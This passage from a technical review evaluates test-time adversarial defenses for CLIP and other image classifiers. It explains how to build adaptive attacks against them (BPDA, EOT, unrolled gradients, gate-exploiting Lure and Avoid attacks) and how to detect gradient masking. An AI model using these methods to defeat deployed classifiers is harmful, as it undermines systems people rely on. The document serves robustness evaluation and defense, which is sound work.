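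MANI-Pure tries to put the noise where the attack is likely to be. A Fourier transform breaks the image into frequencies, which the method groups into bands. It then computes each band's average magnitude Mᵢ and gives the band the weight

wᵢ = 1 / (Mᵢ^γ + ε₀)

where ε₀ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With γ = 1.8, a band with a tenth of another's magnitude gets about 63 times its weight. An inverse Fourier transform turns the weights into a map with one value per pixel, and MANI-Pure multiplies the Gaussian noise by this map.

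As the formulas describe it, however, the last step can't direct noise toward particular frequencies. Gaussian noise is independent from pixel to pixel and stays independent after multiplication by a fixed map, so its expected power is the same at every frequency. The map changes only which parts of the image get more noise.

MANI-Pure also includes an earlier method, FreqPure. At each denoising step, FreqPure restores the low-frequency magnitudes of the input image and keeps the low-frequency phases, which determine where shapes appear, close to the originals. FreqPure accounts for most of the gain on CIFAR-10, where robust accuracy rose from 85.6% to 86.3% with the noise map alone, to 90.2% with FreqPure alone and to 91.0% with both. The test used 512 images, so adding the noise map to FreqPure led to about four more correct classifications.

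FreqPure may also be vulnerable to smooth perturbations like the one in DiffBreak. It preserves the low frequencies of the attacked image, so these perturbations could pass through largely intact. Huang and colleagues report no results for this kind of attack.

The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of MANI-Pure and DiffPure on CIFAR-10, each tested with both CLIP and a WideResNet. The PGD attack averages its gradients over ten random draws.

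| Purifier | Classifier | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 86.5 | 85.6 | 85.4 |
| DiffPure | WideResNet | 90.1 | 56.8 | 63.3 |
| MANI-Pure | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 94.1 | 91.0 | 92.2 |
| MANI-Pure | WideResNet | 92.6 | 61.3 | 78.7 |

On ImageNet at 4/255, MANI-Pure with CLIP had a clean accuracy of 73.1% and kept 67.3% under PGD.

The figures for CLIP look too good. PGD lowers DiffPure's accuracy by 33 points with the WideResNet but by only 1 point with CLIP. Without a purifier, the same attack reduced CLIP's accuracy to 2.2%, so CLIP isn't naturally harder to fool. The attack probably worked badly on the combination of purifier and CLIP.

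The results for another attack also suggest that the PGD gradients were inaccurate. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) computes gradients by replacing a step that has no useful gradient with a simpler one, often by treating the purifier as if it left the image unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* explains that this is a poor approximation of a diffusion purifier, which noticeably alters even clean images. PGD with accurate gradients should therefore do more damage than BPDA, but on CIFAR-10, BPDA reduced the accuracy of MANI-Pure with CLIP to 88.7%, lower than PGD did. Huang and colleagues also tried more PGD steps and found little change, but extra steps don't correct inaccurate gradients.

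### Purifying the embedding: CLIPure

An image at CLIP's usual input size has 150,528 values, while its embedding has at most a few thousand. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *CLIPure*, argue that purification should be easier in this smaller and smoother space. They treat an attack as a random process that turns clean inputs into attacked ones, and purification as a process that runs the other way. Their "purification risk" is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two processes, and they derive a lower bound for it:

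risk ≥ ½ E[ ‖∇ log p(x_adv)‖² σ²Δt ] − KL(p_adv ‖ p_clean)

Here p is the likelihood of an input among clean ones, σ is the amount of randomness in the attack, and Δt is the attack's duration. According to this formula, the risk can be lower where the likelihood changes smoothly and where attacked inputs differ a lot from clean ones. Zhang and colleagues attacked 512 ImageNet images and found that the difference between attacked and clean inputs was several orders of magnitude larger for CLIP embeddings than for pixels.

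The derivation appears to contain a sign error. Zhang and colleagues split the logarithm of a product into two terms, then subtract one from the other when they should add them. With the sign corrected, a larger difference between attacked and clean inputs raises the bound instead of lowering it. The published bound can also be negative, although they derive it as the exact value of a divergence, which is never negative.

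Even with the published sign, the risk could be high when its lower bound is low. Also, the measured difference comes from attacks on plain CLIP, and an attacker who knows about CLIPure can look for a perturbation whose embedding seems normal.

CLIPure has two versions, which differ in how they measure whether an image embedding is normal. CLIPure-Diff uses the part of the image generator DALL-E 2 that produces CLIP image embeddings from text. It adds noise to the image embedding and uses this network to predict the noise, given the text "a photo of a." with no class name. A small prediction error suggests that the embedding is normal, so CLIPure-Diff adjusts the embedding in ten gradient steps to reduce the error.

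CLIPure-Cos needs no generative model. It treats an image embedding as normal if it is close to the embedding of "a photo of a." In practice, Zhang and colleagues average over 80 such templates. Let u be the image embedding and b the text embedding, both scaled to length 1. Each step computes

u ← u + η( b − (u · b)u )

and scales u back to length 1. The expression in brackets is the gradient of the cosine similarity, and it points from u toward b at a right angle to u. Zhang and colleagues use ten steps with η = 30, then choose the class whose text is closest to the final u.

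A step size of 30 is very large for a vector of length 1. If u · b is 0.2 at the start, the first step gives −5u + 30b, which points almost exactly along b. The second step overshoots and lands near the starting point, at about 0.95u + 0.17b after scaling to length 1. Zhang and colleagues themselves later pointed out that the embedding keeps swinging back and forth. In this example, it ends at about 0.87u + 0.35b.

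The score of class k, with text embedding gₖ of length 1, is then

0.87(u · gₖ) + 0.35(b · gₖ)

The first term is plain CLIP's score, slightly reduced. The second is a bonus that depends on the class name, not the image. The image can affect the two weights only through its similarity to b. CLIPure-Cos is therefore close to plain CLIP with a fixed preference for some classes. It cannot detect which class the attacker has pushed the image toward, so there is little reason to expect it to undo an attack.

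Zhang and colleagues originally reported robust accuracies for CLIPure-Cos of 91.1% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 72.6% on ImageNet at 4/255. For CLIPure-Diff, they reported 88.0% and 65.0%. All four figures came from a faulty attack, and the CIFAR-10 figure for CLIPure-Cos collapsed under a correct one.

This failure also weakens the evidence for MANI-Pure. Huang and colleagues tested both defenses on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack and measured robust accuracies of 90.0% for CLIPure and 92.2% for MANI-Pure. A correct attack defeats CLIPure, so their test overestimated its robustness and may have overestimated MANI-Pure's too.

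## Building an attack on the whole defense

An adaptive attacker runs PGD on the complete system instead of plain CLIP. Let S(x, r) be the class scores that the defended system gives image x with random draws r. The attacker wants

δ = argmax Eᵣ[ L( S(x + δ, r), y ) ], with no color value changing by more than ε

where Eᵣ is the average over the draws. Apart from that average, PGD already solves this problem for plain CLIP. The difficulty is getting a useful gradient. If the defense turns image x into image u = T(x) before CLIP classifies it, the chain rule gives

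∇ₓL = Jᵀ ∇ᵤL

Here ∇ᵤL is the gradient of plain CLIP's loss at the defended image, which is easy to compute. J is the matrix of derivatives of T(x) with respect to x, and it describes how the defended image changes when the attacker changes the input. Most of the work in an adaptive attack goes into computing J or finding a good enough substitute.

### Differentiating through an inner loop

Many test-time defenses run their own optimization on each image. An attacker can unroll that loop, treating it as one long calculation and differentiating through every step. If the defense starts from the image and takes gradient steps uₙ₊₁ = uₙ − η∇g(uₙ), then its Jacobian J is a product of factors I − ηHₙ, one per step, where Hₙ is the matrix of second derivatives of g at uₙ.

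Unrolling gives the exact gradient but takes a lot of computation. Hedge Defense needs 21 forward and 20 backward passes to classify one image, as Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) note in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*. An attack with 100 steps and 20 random draws per step would need 82,000 passes just to run the defense, while 100 steps of PGD on plain CLIP take 200. The attacker also has to keep every step of the defense's loop in memory or recompute it.

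Long loops can also cause numerical problems. If each step multiplies a derivative by 0.8, a hundred steps shrink it to about 0.0000000002, which 16-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. With a multiplier of −1.2, it grows to about 80 million. PGD uses only the gradient's signs, so a small gradient is not a problem by itself, but a gradient of zero gives the attack no direction.

Unrolling can also fail on a very short loop, because counterattacks often follow the sign of a gradient, as PGD does. A tiny change to the image leaves almost all of those signs the same, so the derivative of a signed step is zero nearly everywhere. Unrolling then gives the attacker the same gradient as treating the counterattack as a fixed pattern, but takes more computation.

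R-TPT has a similar problem. In *ATAC*, Su and Balogh (2025) ran it with a single step of Adam, an optimizer that divides the first gradient by its own size. That step moves each prompt value up or down by about 0.005 regardless of the gradient's size, so it behaves like a signed step. To get around this, an attacker can replace sign(g) with a smooth function such as tanh(g/s) when computing gradients, with s small enough to resemble the real step.

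When unrolling the whole loop takes too much computation, the attacker can shorten it. Croce and colleagues made adversarial images against a five-step version of Hedge Defense and tested them on the full twenty-step version. Even a single step may be enough. This approximation fails if the later steps undo what the early ones did, so the final test has to use the complete defense. Repeating the attack with a slightly longer loop can show whether the short one missed much.

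### Replacing steps that have no useful gradient

The output of a hard threshold stays constant until the input crosses it, and then jumps. BPDA runs the real threshold in the forward pass and uses a smooth function to compute the gradient. For a gate that opens when a score τ exceeds 0.85, a natural choice is

w = 1 / (1 + exp(−40(τ − 0.85)))

This function rises from 0.12 at τ = 0.80 to 0.88 at τ = 0.90, so the attacker gets a strong signal near the threshold. At τ = 0.5, the slope is only about 0.00003, which is too small to be a useful signal, but the attacker can fix this by adding τ to the objective. It also helps to run two attacks on each image, one that keeps the gate closed and fools plain CLIP and one that opens the gate and fools the corrected result, and keep whichever works.

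For steps that change the image, the simplest version of BPDA treats the defense as if it returned the image unchanged, which makes J the identity matrix. The attacker then needs only one ordinary backward pass through CLIP per attack step, however long the defense's loop is. The approximation works best when the defense makes small changes to individual pixels.

Ignoring a defense's transformation when computing the gradient works badly if the transformation moves pixels. Rotating a 224-pixel-wide image by five degrees shifts the middle of each edge by about ten pixels, so an attacker who ignores the rotation applies the gradient to the wrong pixels. Rotation, cropping and resizing all have usable gradients, so there is no reason to approximate them.

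An attacker can often improve on the identity approximation without backpropagating through every step of the defense. SOAP, for example, adjusts an image in several steps until two altered copies of it get similar predictions. Croce and colleagues attacked SOAP by averaging the gradients at all the intermediate images, which pushes every stage of the cleaning toward a wrong answer.

### Randomness and transferred images

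If the defense makes random choices, the gradient from one run may point the wrong way for the next. EOT averages over K draws:

g = (1/K) Σₖ ∇ₓ L( S(x + δ, rₖ), y )

Averaging the gradient over K draws takes K times the computation but reduces the noise only by a factor of √K. Suppose the gradient for one color value averages 0.001 and has a standard deviation of 0.01 across draws. If the noise is roughly normal, the average of ten draws has the right sign 62% of the time, a hundred draws 84% and four hundred 98%. Croce and colleagues used 4 draws per step against Hedge Defense but 200 against ADP, a purifier that adds heavy noise.

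EOT works poorly when different random draws require different perturbations, as Wang, Fu and colleagues found with diffusion purifiers. Fixing the draws removes the need to average over them and shows how much of the measured robustness depends on the attacker not knowing them.

The test that takes the least compute is a transfer attack, which makes adversarial images using the undefended model and then runs them through the defended system. This is the defense-unaware attack, and an adaptive attack should lower accuracy at least as much. If it doesn't, something is wrong with the adaptive attack. An evaluator should count an image as broken if either attack fools the system.

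AutoAttack is a poor source of images for transfer. By default it returns the original image if its attack fails or if the model was already wrong, so a set of "attacked" images may include many clean ones. It also doesn't optimize for higher confidence in the wrong label once the label has flipped. Croce and colleagues found that a defense called SODEF kept 60.9% accuracy on images transferred with AutoAttack, but only 52.2% when they used APGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD, and transferred every perturbation, including failed ones.

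### What happened to nine earlier defenses

Croce and colleagues used these tools on nine test-time defenses for conventional image classifiers. The table shows robust accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10. "Static model" is the same classifier without the test-time defense. The budget is 2/255 for closed-loop control and 8/255 for the other defenses.

| Defense | What worked | Reported | Re-attacked | Static model |
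|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF (layer based on a differential equation) | Transfer | 57.8 | 52.2 | 53.9 |
| Closed-loop control (corrects activations) | BPDA | 34.5 | 5.6 | 0.0 |
| Hedge Defense | Transfer, BPDA, EOT | 65.7 | 61.0 | 63.0 |
| Anti-adversary | Queries that return only a label | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 |
| SOAP | BPDA with intermediate images | 51.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| ATLD+ (one step guided by an attack detector) | Direct gradients | 65.1 | 12.6 | 7.7 |
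| AID-Purifier (several steps guided by an attack detector) | BPDA | 52.7 | 43.8 | 49.3 |
| Contrastive reversal (restores agreement between altered copies) | BPDA, EOT | 63.8 | 58.4 | 59.4 |
| ADP (adds noise, then removes it) | Direct gradients, EOT | 69.7 | 33.7 | 0.0 |

The 34.5% for closed-loop control comes from Croce and colleagues' reproduction of the original test, since they could not match the published 50%. The original paper had argued that an adaptive attack was infeasible because the gradients were too hard to calculate. BPDA with the same 20 steps of PGD reduced accuracy to 9.5%, and APGD reduced it to 5.6%.

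Five of the nine defenses ran on top of adversarially trained classifiers. Four of them made the classifier slightly worse, by 1.0 to 5.5 points, and the fifth, Anti-adversary, made no difference. Anti-adversary increases the model's confidence in the class it already predicts, so it shouldn't change the decision. But it flattens the loss surface so much that attacks relying on scores or gradients get stuck. RayS, which needs only the predicted label, gave 66.6% with and without the defense.

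Hedge Defense can correct some decisions, but it can also push a correctly classified image over the decision boundary if the attacker has already moved it close. On adversarial images made against the static model, the defense appeared to raise accuracy from 63.0% to 65.9%. Images made against a five-step version of the defense reduced accuracy to 61.1%.

The other four defenses started from classifiers with little or no robustness, and all four improved it. ADP's gain was large, at 33.7 points, but ADP made classification 176 times slower and left the classifier far less robust than the adversarially trained ones in the same table. Croce and colleagues still describe test-time defense as a promising direction.

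They recommend that anyone evaluating such a defense should:

1. Transfer attacks from the static model, and from other models if possible, including perturbations that failed to fool their source.
2. Run query attacks on the defended system, both with class scores (Square Attack) and with labels alone (RayS), and check that it does better than the static model.
3. Attack the full defense with gradients where possible, using several losses and restarts.
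4. Try BPDA if the gradients fail, with more than one approximation.
5. Use EOT for random defenses, or fix the seed at each attack step.
6. Design an attack for the particular defense, and make sure it does more damage than the standard ones.

They also recommend weighing any gain against the extra computation. The comparison in the second recommendation needs changing for CLIP, because plain CLIP has almost no robustness and nearly any defense will beat it. A fine-tuned encoder under an equally well-informed attack is a fairer baseline.

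### Attacking TTC

The adaptive attack that Xing and colleagues wrote down without reporting a result approximates TTC's output with one step from a random start δ⁰:

φ(x) ≈ x + δ⁰ + η ∇_δ ‖f(x + δ⁰) − f(x)‖

The attacker then uses PGD to raise the classification loss of φ(x) instead of x. At each step, the attacker draws δ⁰, computes the counterattack, classifies the result and differentiates the loss with respect to the image. This requires second derivatives because φ already contains a gradient.

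The formula omits TTC's gate, which an implementation has to add. It also uses one random start, and averaging over several would be safer. Finally, the formula uses the raw gradient, whereas *Diversifying Counterattacks* (Jiang et al.) writes TTC's update with the gradient's sign. If TTC's code does the same, the second derivatives vanish unless the attacker replaces the sign with a smooth approximation.

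An easier attack exploits the gate. If an image fools plain CLIP and drifts by at least 0.2, TTC adds only random noise, which gives almost no protection at 4/255.

Su and Balogh tried both routes. Their "Lure" attack keeps the drift low so the counterattack starts, and raises the classification loss of the counterattacked image. Their "Avoid" attack raises both plain CLIP's loss and the drift, so the counterattack never starts. Both attacks replace the threshold with a sigmoid and average the drift over 40 noise draws. On six datasets at 4/255, TTC's accuracy fell from 16.5% under ordinary PGD to 1.1% under Lure and 2.4% under Avoid.

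The comparison isn't exact, because Su and Balogh list a counterattack budget of 2/255 for the adaptive test, while the 16.5% comes from TTC with a budget of 4/255. Still, the adaptive attacks took only ten steps and left almost no accuracy. TTC's best-known result is 39.2% at 1/255, but neither paper includes an adaptive test at that budget, so it is unknown how much of that accuracy would remain.

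### ATAC: correcting the embedding with rotated copies

ATAC, short for Augmentation-based Test-time Adversarial Correction, dates from November 2025 and is the method that Su and Balogh introduce. It makes five altered copies of the image: a mirror image and rotations of 15 and 30 degrees in each direction. CLIP embeds the original as f and the copies as f₁ to f₅. ATAC then computes the shifts and their average:

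dᵢ = f − fᵢ, d̄ = (1/5) Σᵢ dᵢ

The idea is that rotating an attacked image partly breaks the perturbation, so all five copies should move back in roughly the same direction. A clean image has no perturbation to break, and its copies should scatter. ATAC measures the agreement as

τ = (1/5) Σᵢ cos(dᵢ, d̄)

and corrects the embedding only if τ exceeds 0.85. If the five shifts have equal length and are all at right angles to one another, τ is 0.45. It reaches 0.85 when the typical cosine between two shifts is about 0.65.

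The printed correction is f + 7d̄, which ATAC then scales to length 1. The plus sign contradicts the explanation. Since d̄ points from the copies to the original, adding it moves the embedding away from the copies and further in the direction of the attack. The explanation requires f − 7d̄.

For example, suppose the score gap between the right class and a wrong one is −0.06 for the attacked original and −0.02 on average for the copies, so d̄ has a gap of −0.04. Subtracting 7d̄ changes the original's gap to +0.22 and recovers the right class, while adding 7d̄ changes it to −0.34. ATAC's reported results are hard to explain with the printed sign, so the experiments probably used the opposite one. Anyone reimplementing ATAC should check the sign in the code first.

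The example also shows why ATAC can be so effective against ordinary attacks. CLIP still misclassifies the average copy, so averaging the copies would fail. ATAC uses the copies only to find a direction, then moves the embedding far past them in that direction.

### Why ATAC does better on attacked images than on clean ones

ATAC averaged 80.9% accuracy over 13 datasets under ten-step PGD on plain CLIP at 4/255, compared with 33.1% for R-TPT and 19.7% for TTC. ATAC's accuracy on clean images was 60.2%.

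True robust accuracy can't be higher than clean accuracy, because an attacker can leave an image unchanged. The 80.9% therefore overestimates ATAC's robust accuracy by at least 20 points.

Su and Balogh investigated this oddity and suspected that the attack reveals the true label. PGD pushes each image away from its true class, so the direction of the push contains information about the label. ATAC estimates that direction and reverses it. The clearest case is Country211, where plain CLIP can tell where a clean photo was taken only 15.3% of the time, but ATAC gets 65.6% of the attacked photos right. The photos themselves can't have become easier to place, so the extra information must come from the attacker's use of the label.

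To test this, they changed how much the attack relied on the true label. The table shows average accuracy in percent over six datasets. All of these attacks target plain CLIP.

| Attack | Plain CLIP | ATAC |
|---|---|---|
| PGD at 4/255 | 0.0 | 81.4 |
| PGD at 127.5/255 | 0.0 | 88.7 |
| PGD that stops when the label flips | 0.0 | 54.1 |
| PGD that moves the embedding without using a label | 10.0 | 37.5 |
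| PGD toward a chosen wrong class | 0.2 | 35.4 |

The results fit their explanation well. ATAC's accuracy rises when the attacker pushes harder against the true class and falls when the attacker stops early or uses a different objective. AutoAttack also fits the pattern. It stops pushing once the label has flipped, and it left ATAC with 60.2% accuracy on the same six datasets.

The strangest result is at a budget of 127.5/255, where ATAC's measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 98.3%. With that budget, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform gray. ATAC makes no random choices, so it would assign all the gray images to one class and get 10% right, since CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes. Su and Balogh included this budget to test their hypothesis, not to claim robustness, but the result shows how far this kind of attack can be from the worst case.

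They also argue that ATAC remains at least as good as its competitors when the attack has little or no access to the true label. The evidence is weak. They didn't run R-TPT under the targeted attack, and ATAC's scores under that attack were higher than R-TPT's under ordinary PGD on three of the six datasets and lower on the other three. An attacker also doesn't need to know anything about ATAC to aim for a wrong class, and that alone removed more than half of ATAC's measured accuracy.

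### ATAC against an attacker who knows it

Only ATAC's gate needs a differentiable substitute, because CLIP, the rotations and the correction all have gradients. Su and Balogh replaced the gate with the sigmoid given earlier for τ and built the same two kinds of attack as for TTC. Lure raises τ and the loss of the corrected embedding, while Avoid lowers τ and raises plain CLIP's loss. Su and Balogh describe both attacks as using EOT, but ATAC's five alterations are fixed, so there are no random draws to average over.

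The table gives robust accuracy in percent at 4/255.

| Dataset | ATAC: PGD on CLIP | ATAC: Lure | ATAC: Avoid | TTC: PGD on CLIP | TTC: Lure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR100 | 86.3 | 5.8 | 11.3 | 9.1 | 0.8 |
| Caltech256 | 90.9 | 15.8 | 47.5 | 27.3 | 4.6 |
| OxfordPets | 87.5 | 10.8 | 45.8 | 24.6 | 0.0 |
| StanfordCars | 70.8 | 4.2 | 18.3 | 12.8 | 0.0 |
| EuroSAT | 66.6 | 6.3 | 9.2 | 13.6 | 0.8 |
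| DTD | 76.1 | 3.3 | 15.4 | 11.4 | 0.4 |
| Average | 79.7 | 7.7 | 24.6 | 16.5 | 1.1 |

The averages here are calculated from the six rows and differ slightly from those in the paper, where ATAC falls from 76.7% to 7.2% and TTC from 16.5% to 1.3%. The paper doesn't give the number of images in the adaptive tests, but every adaptive figure is a whole multiple of 1/240, so there were probably 240 per dataset. If so, ATAC classified 111 of 1,440 images correctly under Lure, and TTC classified 16. The margin of error on ATAC's average would be about 1.4 points either way, so the difference between the two defenses isn't due to chance.

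Su and Balogh call the remaining 7.7% accuracy "nontrivial", which is fair in one sense. Plain CLIP gets almost nothing right at this budget, and PMG-AFT, fine-tuned on TinyImageNet, averages 7.6% on these datasets. ATAC also has much better clean accuracy than PMG-AFT, 57% compared with 34%.

But PMG-AFT is an ordinary network that PGD can attack directly. Lure was a first attempt at attacking a new system, and it took only ten steps with one loss. More steps, restarts or a better objective could lower the 7.7%.

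The Avoid attack can clearly be improved. It keeps raising plain CLIP's loss after the label has flipped, which makes the shifts line up and opens ATAC's gate. CLIP's low temperature also makes the loss much larger than τ, and the attack weights the two equally, so it probably does little to keep the gate closed. A better version would flip the label by a small margin and use the remaining steps to lower τ.

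The sign error may matter here too, because the pseudocode for Lure repeats the printed f + 7d̄. If the attack code used that sign and the defense used the opposite one, Lure was optimizing against a correction that ATAC doesn't make. ATAC's true robustness could then be well below 7.7%.

Su and Balogh count the slower attack as a further benefit of ATAC, since ten steps took 0.65 seconds per image against ATAC and about 0.15 seconds against TTC. But the delay will hardly deter anyone, because even a thousand steps against ATAC would take only about a minute per image at the same speed.

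### Adaptive tests of the other CLIP defenses

Adaptive results for CLIP defenses are scarce. In this table, "ordinary" means the standard attack in the same study, and accuracies are in percent.

| Defense | Data | Ordinary | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | Six datasets | 16.5 | 1.1 |
| ATAC | Six datasets | 79.7 | 7.7 |
| MAC | Ten datasets | 45.2 | 17.5 |
| Backdoor as Probe | ImageNet | 39.6 | 27.2 |
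| SS-TPT | Caltech101 | 81.0 | 69.3 |
| SS-TPT | DTD | 34.6 | 22.1 |
| RITA | Study average | 52.7 | 53.4 |

The last column is not a fair ranking of the defenses, because the budgets, encoders, datasets and quality of the attacks differ. ATAC and TTC fell furthest, but they faced attacks that tried both sides of the gate. The attack on Backdoor as Probe left out the correction steps, and the one on RITA did less damage than ordinary PGD. CLIPure isn't in the table because its original attack was faulty.

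MAC's 17.5% probably also overstates its robustness. In *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder*, Kim and Um describe an attack that runs the full defense forward but treats it as the identity when computing gradients. This description suggests that the attack ignored MAC's rotations, shifts and rescaling in the backward pass, which would have assigned many gradients to the wrong pixels. The attack also appears to use only one fresh set of views per step.

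In the same study, the DI attack reduced MAC's accuracy to 21.3%, even though it was computed on plain CLIP. An attack with full knowledge of MAC should reduce accuracy by more than four points beyond that. The first things to try would be differentiating through the rotations and averaging over more views.

The same study lists R-TPT at 36.2% under the "MAC-adaptive" attack. This isn't an adaptive result for R-TPT, since the attack targeted MAC's pipeline.

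Neither the DOC paper nor its supplement reports an adaptive test. Jiang and colleagues present their results at 8/255 as relevant to adaptive attacks, but those results come from PGD and Carlini–Wagner with a larger budget, and neither attack takes DOC into account. The main results for R-TPT, drift gating, FPT-Noise and ReACT-CLIP also assume an attacker who doesn't know about the defense.

An attack on DOC could start from the one on TTC. DOC's gate is a smooth function, so the attacker needs no substitute for it. If the attacker raises the drift score from 0.17 (the threshold) to 0.22, the counterattack's weight falls below 1% and little but random noise remains. For R-TPT, the attacker could ignore the prompt tuning at first and use EOT to fool the average over random crops, because that average provides most of the measured robustness. The attacker would then need to test the resulting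 images on the full method, with tuning and weighting switched on.

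## Finding out whether gradients are masked

If an evaluator attacks the whole defense and still measures high robust accuracy, there may be few adversarial images within the perturbation budget, or there may be many that the attack misses because the gradients don't lead to them. The second case is called gradient masking. It gives little protection, because an attacker can still find the images by repairing the gradients or using an attack that doesn't rely on them.

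In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses from one machine-learning conference that were all claimed to withstand a fully informed attacker, and found masking in seven. Their attacks reduced six of the seven to 9% accuracy or less, while the other kept 55%.

### How gradients go wrong

Athalye and colleagues describe three causes of masked gradients. One is "shattered" gradients, which are missing or incorrect because an operation has no derivative, is numerically unstable, or has a derivative that doesn't lead toward a higher loss. TTC's hard threshold and signed steps fall into this category, and BPDA is the usual remedy.

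Stochastic gradients come from defenses that make random choices, such as R-TPT with its random crops, and the remedy is EOT.

Long inner loops cause vanishing and exploding gradients, which Athalye and colleagues propose to avoid by reparameterization. The attacker looks for a function h whose outputs the purifier leaves unchanged, then searches for an input z such that the image h(z) fools the classifier. For example, if a purifier replaces each image with the nearest one that an image generator can produce, the attacker can search among the generator's own images. These pass through the purifier unchanged, so the attacker doesn't need the loop's gradient. The image they find must still lie within the budget.

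A single defense can have all three problems, and fixing one doesn't fix the others. An evaluator can also lose the gradient through a mistake in the attack code, even when every step of the defense has a usable derivative, as happened with CLIPure.

### What the warning signs prove

The best possible attack follows a few simple rules. For example, it never does worse with a larger budget. If an attack's results break one of these rules, that attack must have missed some adversarial images, but the results don't show why.

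Räber and colleagues tested one compression model with badly masked gradients and others with usable gradients. The table shows ResNet50's accuracy in percent at 4/255. The last three columns differ only in how the attacker computed the gradient of the compression step: directly, by treating the step as if it changed nothing, or with a network trained to imitate it.

| Compression model | No attack | Attack on plain classifier | Direct gradient | Identity | Imitation network |
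|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.7 | 48.8 | 78.8 | 10.9 | 1.0 |
| HiFiC | 61.5 | 59.5 | 11.8 | 44.7 | 24.0 |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.7 | 59.8 | 35.9 | 56.4 | 47.6 |
| JPEG | 70.3 | 65.7 | 8.7 | 18.7 | 5.2 |

With Hyperprior, the direct gradient is useless, and an attack that ignores the compression does far more damage. With HiFiC and CRDR, the direct gradient works best. With JPEG, it works fairly well, but the imitation network's gradient works better.

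**Robust accuracy above clean accuracy**, as in ATAC's results, proves that the attack was far from the worst case, because true robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy on the same images. If the defense is random, though, an excess of a fraction of a point may be chance. Robust accuracy just below clean accuracy doesn't show that the defense works, because a completely ineffective attack gives the same result.

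**Accuracy doesn't fall as the budget grows.** If accuracy rises, that proves the attack at the larger budget missed adversarial images that exist. Accuracy that stays flat is also suspicious, especially at large budgets, where it should eventually drop to the level of guessing. Hyperprior's accuracy was 79.2% at 8/255 and 77.8% at 16/255, even after 400 attack steps.

A curve that falls as the budget grows proves much less, because even a weak attack succeeds more often with a larger budget. Räber and colleagues argue that a defense that fails at large budgets is more likely to be genuinely robust at small ones, because the budget changes only the size of the search space. But a falling curve can still overstate robustness. Under ten steps of PGD, high-realism CRDR's accuracy fell from 36.1% at 4/255 to 13.9% at 16/255. After 400 steps, its accuracy at 4/255 was only 19.2%, a little over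 half the ten-step figure.

**A black-box attack should not beat a white-box one**, because a white-box attacker has full access to the defended system and can run any attack that a black-box attacker can. If transferred images or queries lower accuracy more than a gradient attack does, the gradient attack needs fixing. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) recommends comparing the attacks image by image, because a gradient attack can succeed more often overall and still fail on many images where a query attack succeeds. It suggests examining those images to find out why the gradient attack failed.

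A defense may still mask its gradients even if black-box attacks do worse than gradient-based ones, because black-box attacks can fail for other reasons. They may need more than 100,000 queries per image, and Carlini and colleagues say the most common reason they fail is that the defense is random. Both kinds of attack can therefore do badly against a defense that masks its gradients and makes random choices.

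**More steps or restarts that change nothing.** This sign is the most ambiguous, because an attack also stops improving when it has found everything it can. Carlini and colleagues advise doubling the number of steps until accuracy stops falling. High-realism CRDR lost less than two points of accuracy at 4/255 between 100 and 400 steps, which suggests the attack was close to its limit. Hyperprior's accuracy also hardly changed, but it stayed at the clean level. Replacing its gradients with random numbers made almost no difference, which showed that they were masked.

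Comparing the main attack with cruder ones gives two more signs of masking. A single large gradient step shouldn't beat an attack with many steps. If it does, the longer attack has probably got stuck. Random guessing also shouldn't find adversarial images that a gradient attack misses. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying a few hundred thousand random perturbations on each of about a hundred images. This is practical for plain CLIP but hardly for R-TPT, which with 64 views per guess would need 1.28 billion passes through the image encoder to test 200,000 guesses on each of 100 images.

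These signs indicate masking only if the attacker computed gradients through the defense. Most attacks in the CLIP literature used plain CLIP's gradients. When ReACT-CLIP scores higher at 16/255 than at 1/255, or ATAC scores higher on attacked images than on clean ones, the attack targeted plain CLIP instead of the defended model. Those results don't show whether the defense's own gradients are usable.

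### A defense that passed the checklist

Athalye and colleagues listed five signs of gradient masking and warned that the list might not cover every case. Researchers nevertheless began to treat the absence of all five as proof that a defense didn't rely on masking. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presents parametric noise injection as a counterexample. This defense adds random noise to a network's weights or internal outputs and learns during training how much to add. Its inventors had tested it for the five signs and found none.

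Popovic and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on attacked images from 100 ImageNet classes, with and without the noise. Under ten-step PGD with a budget of 4/255, the network without noise kept 50.9% accuracy, and one with noise in its weights kept 60.6%. When the attack averaged its gradients over 25 random draws, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.5%, more than 6 points below the network without noise. The same reversal occurred in all 16 comparisons, which covered two architectures, two budgets and several ways of adding the noise.

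The checklist may have missed the masking because it was only partial. A noisy gradient still points in the right direction more often than not, so extra steps and larger budgets help the attack as expected. Noise also weakens black-box attacks, so they don't outperform gradient-based ones. Popovic and colleagues relied on the inventors' report that the defense had passed the checklist and didn't repeat those tests, but their EOT results are clear without them.

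They recommend adding an EOT attack to the checklist but acknowledge that it would still miss some masking. Carlini and colleagues likewise describe their longer checklist as neither necessary nor sufficient. A warning sign is therefore a good reason to reject a result, but finding none is only weak evidence that the result is right.

### The missing link in CLIPure

CLIPure takes ten gradient steps to move the image embedding toward what it treats as normal, so the code has to compute a gradient inside the defense. It does so with the PyTorch function torch.autograd.grad. PyTorch normally records each operation so that it can differentiate the result later, but by default (create_graph=False) this function returns a gradient without any record of how it was computed.

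When an attacker then differentiates the whole defense, PyTorch treats every inner gradient as a constant. The purifier still moves the embedding, but the attacker's gradient omits how that movement depends on the image. Each step of an inner loop has the Jacobian I − ηH, where H is the matrix of second derivatives, but the attack uses only I.

Zhang and colleagues had set a similarly named option, retain_graph=True, which only keeps stored values available for another backward pass. The attack therefore ran without an error message and returned plausible numbers, so the mistake was not visible in the output.

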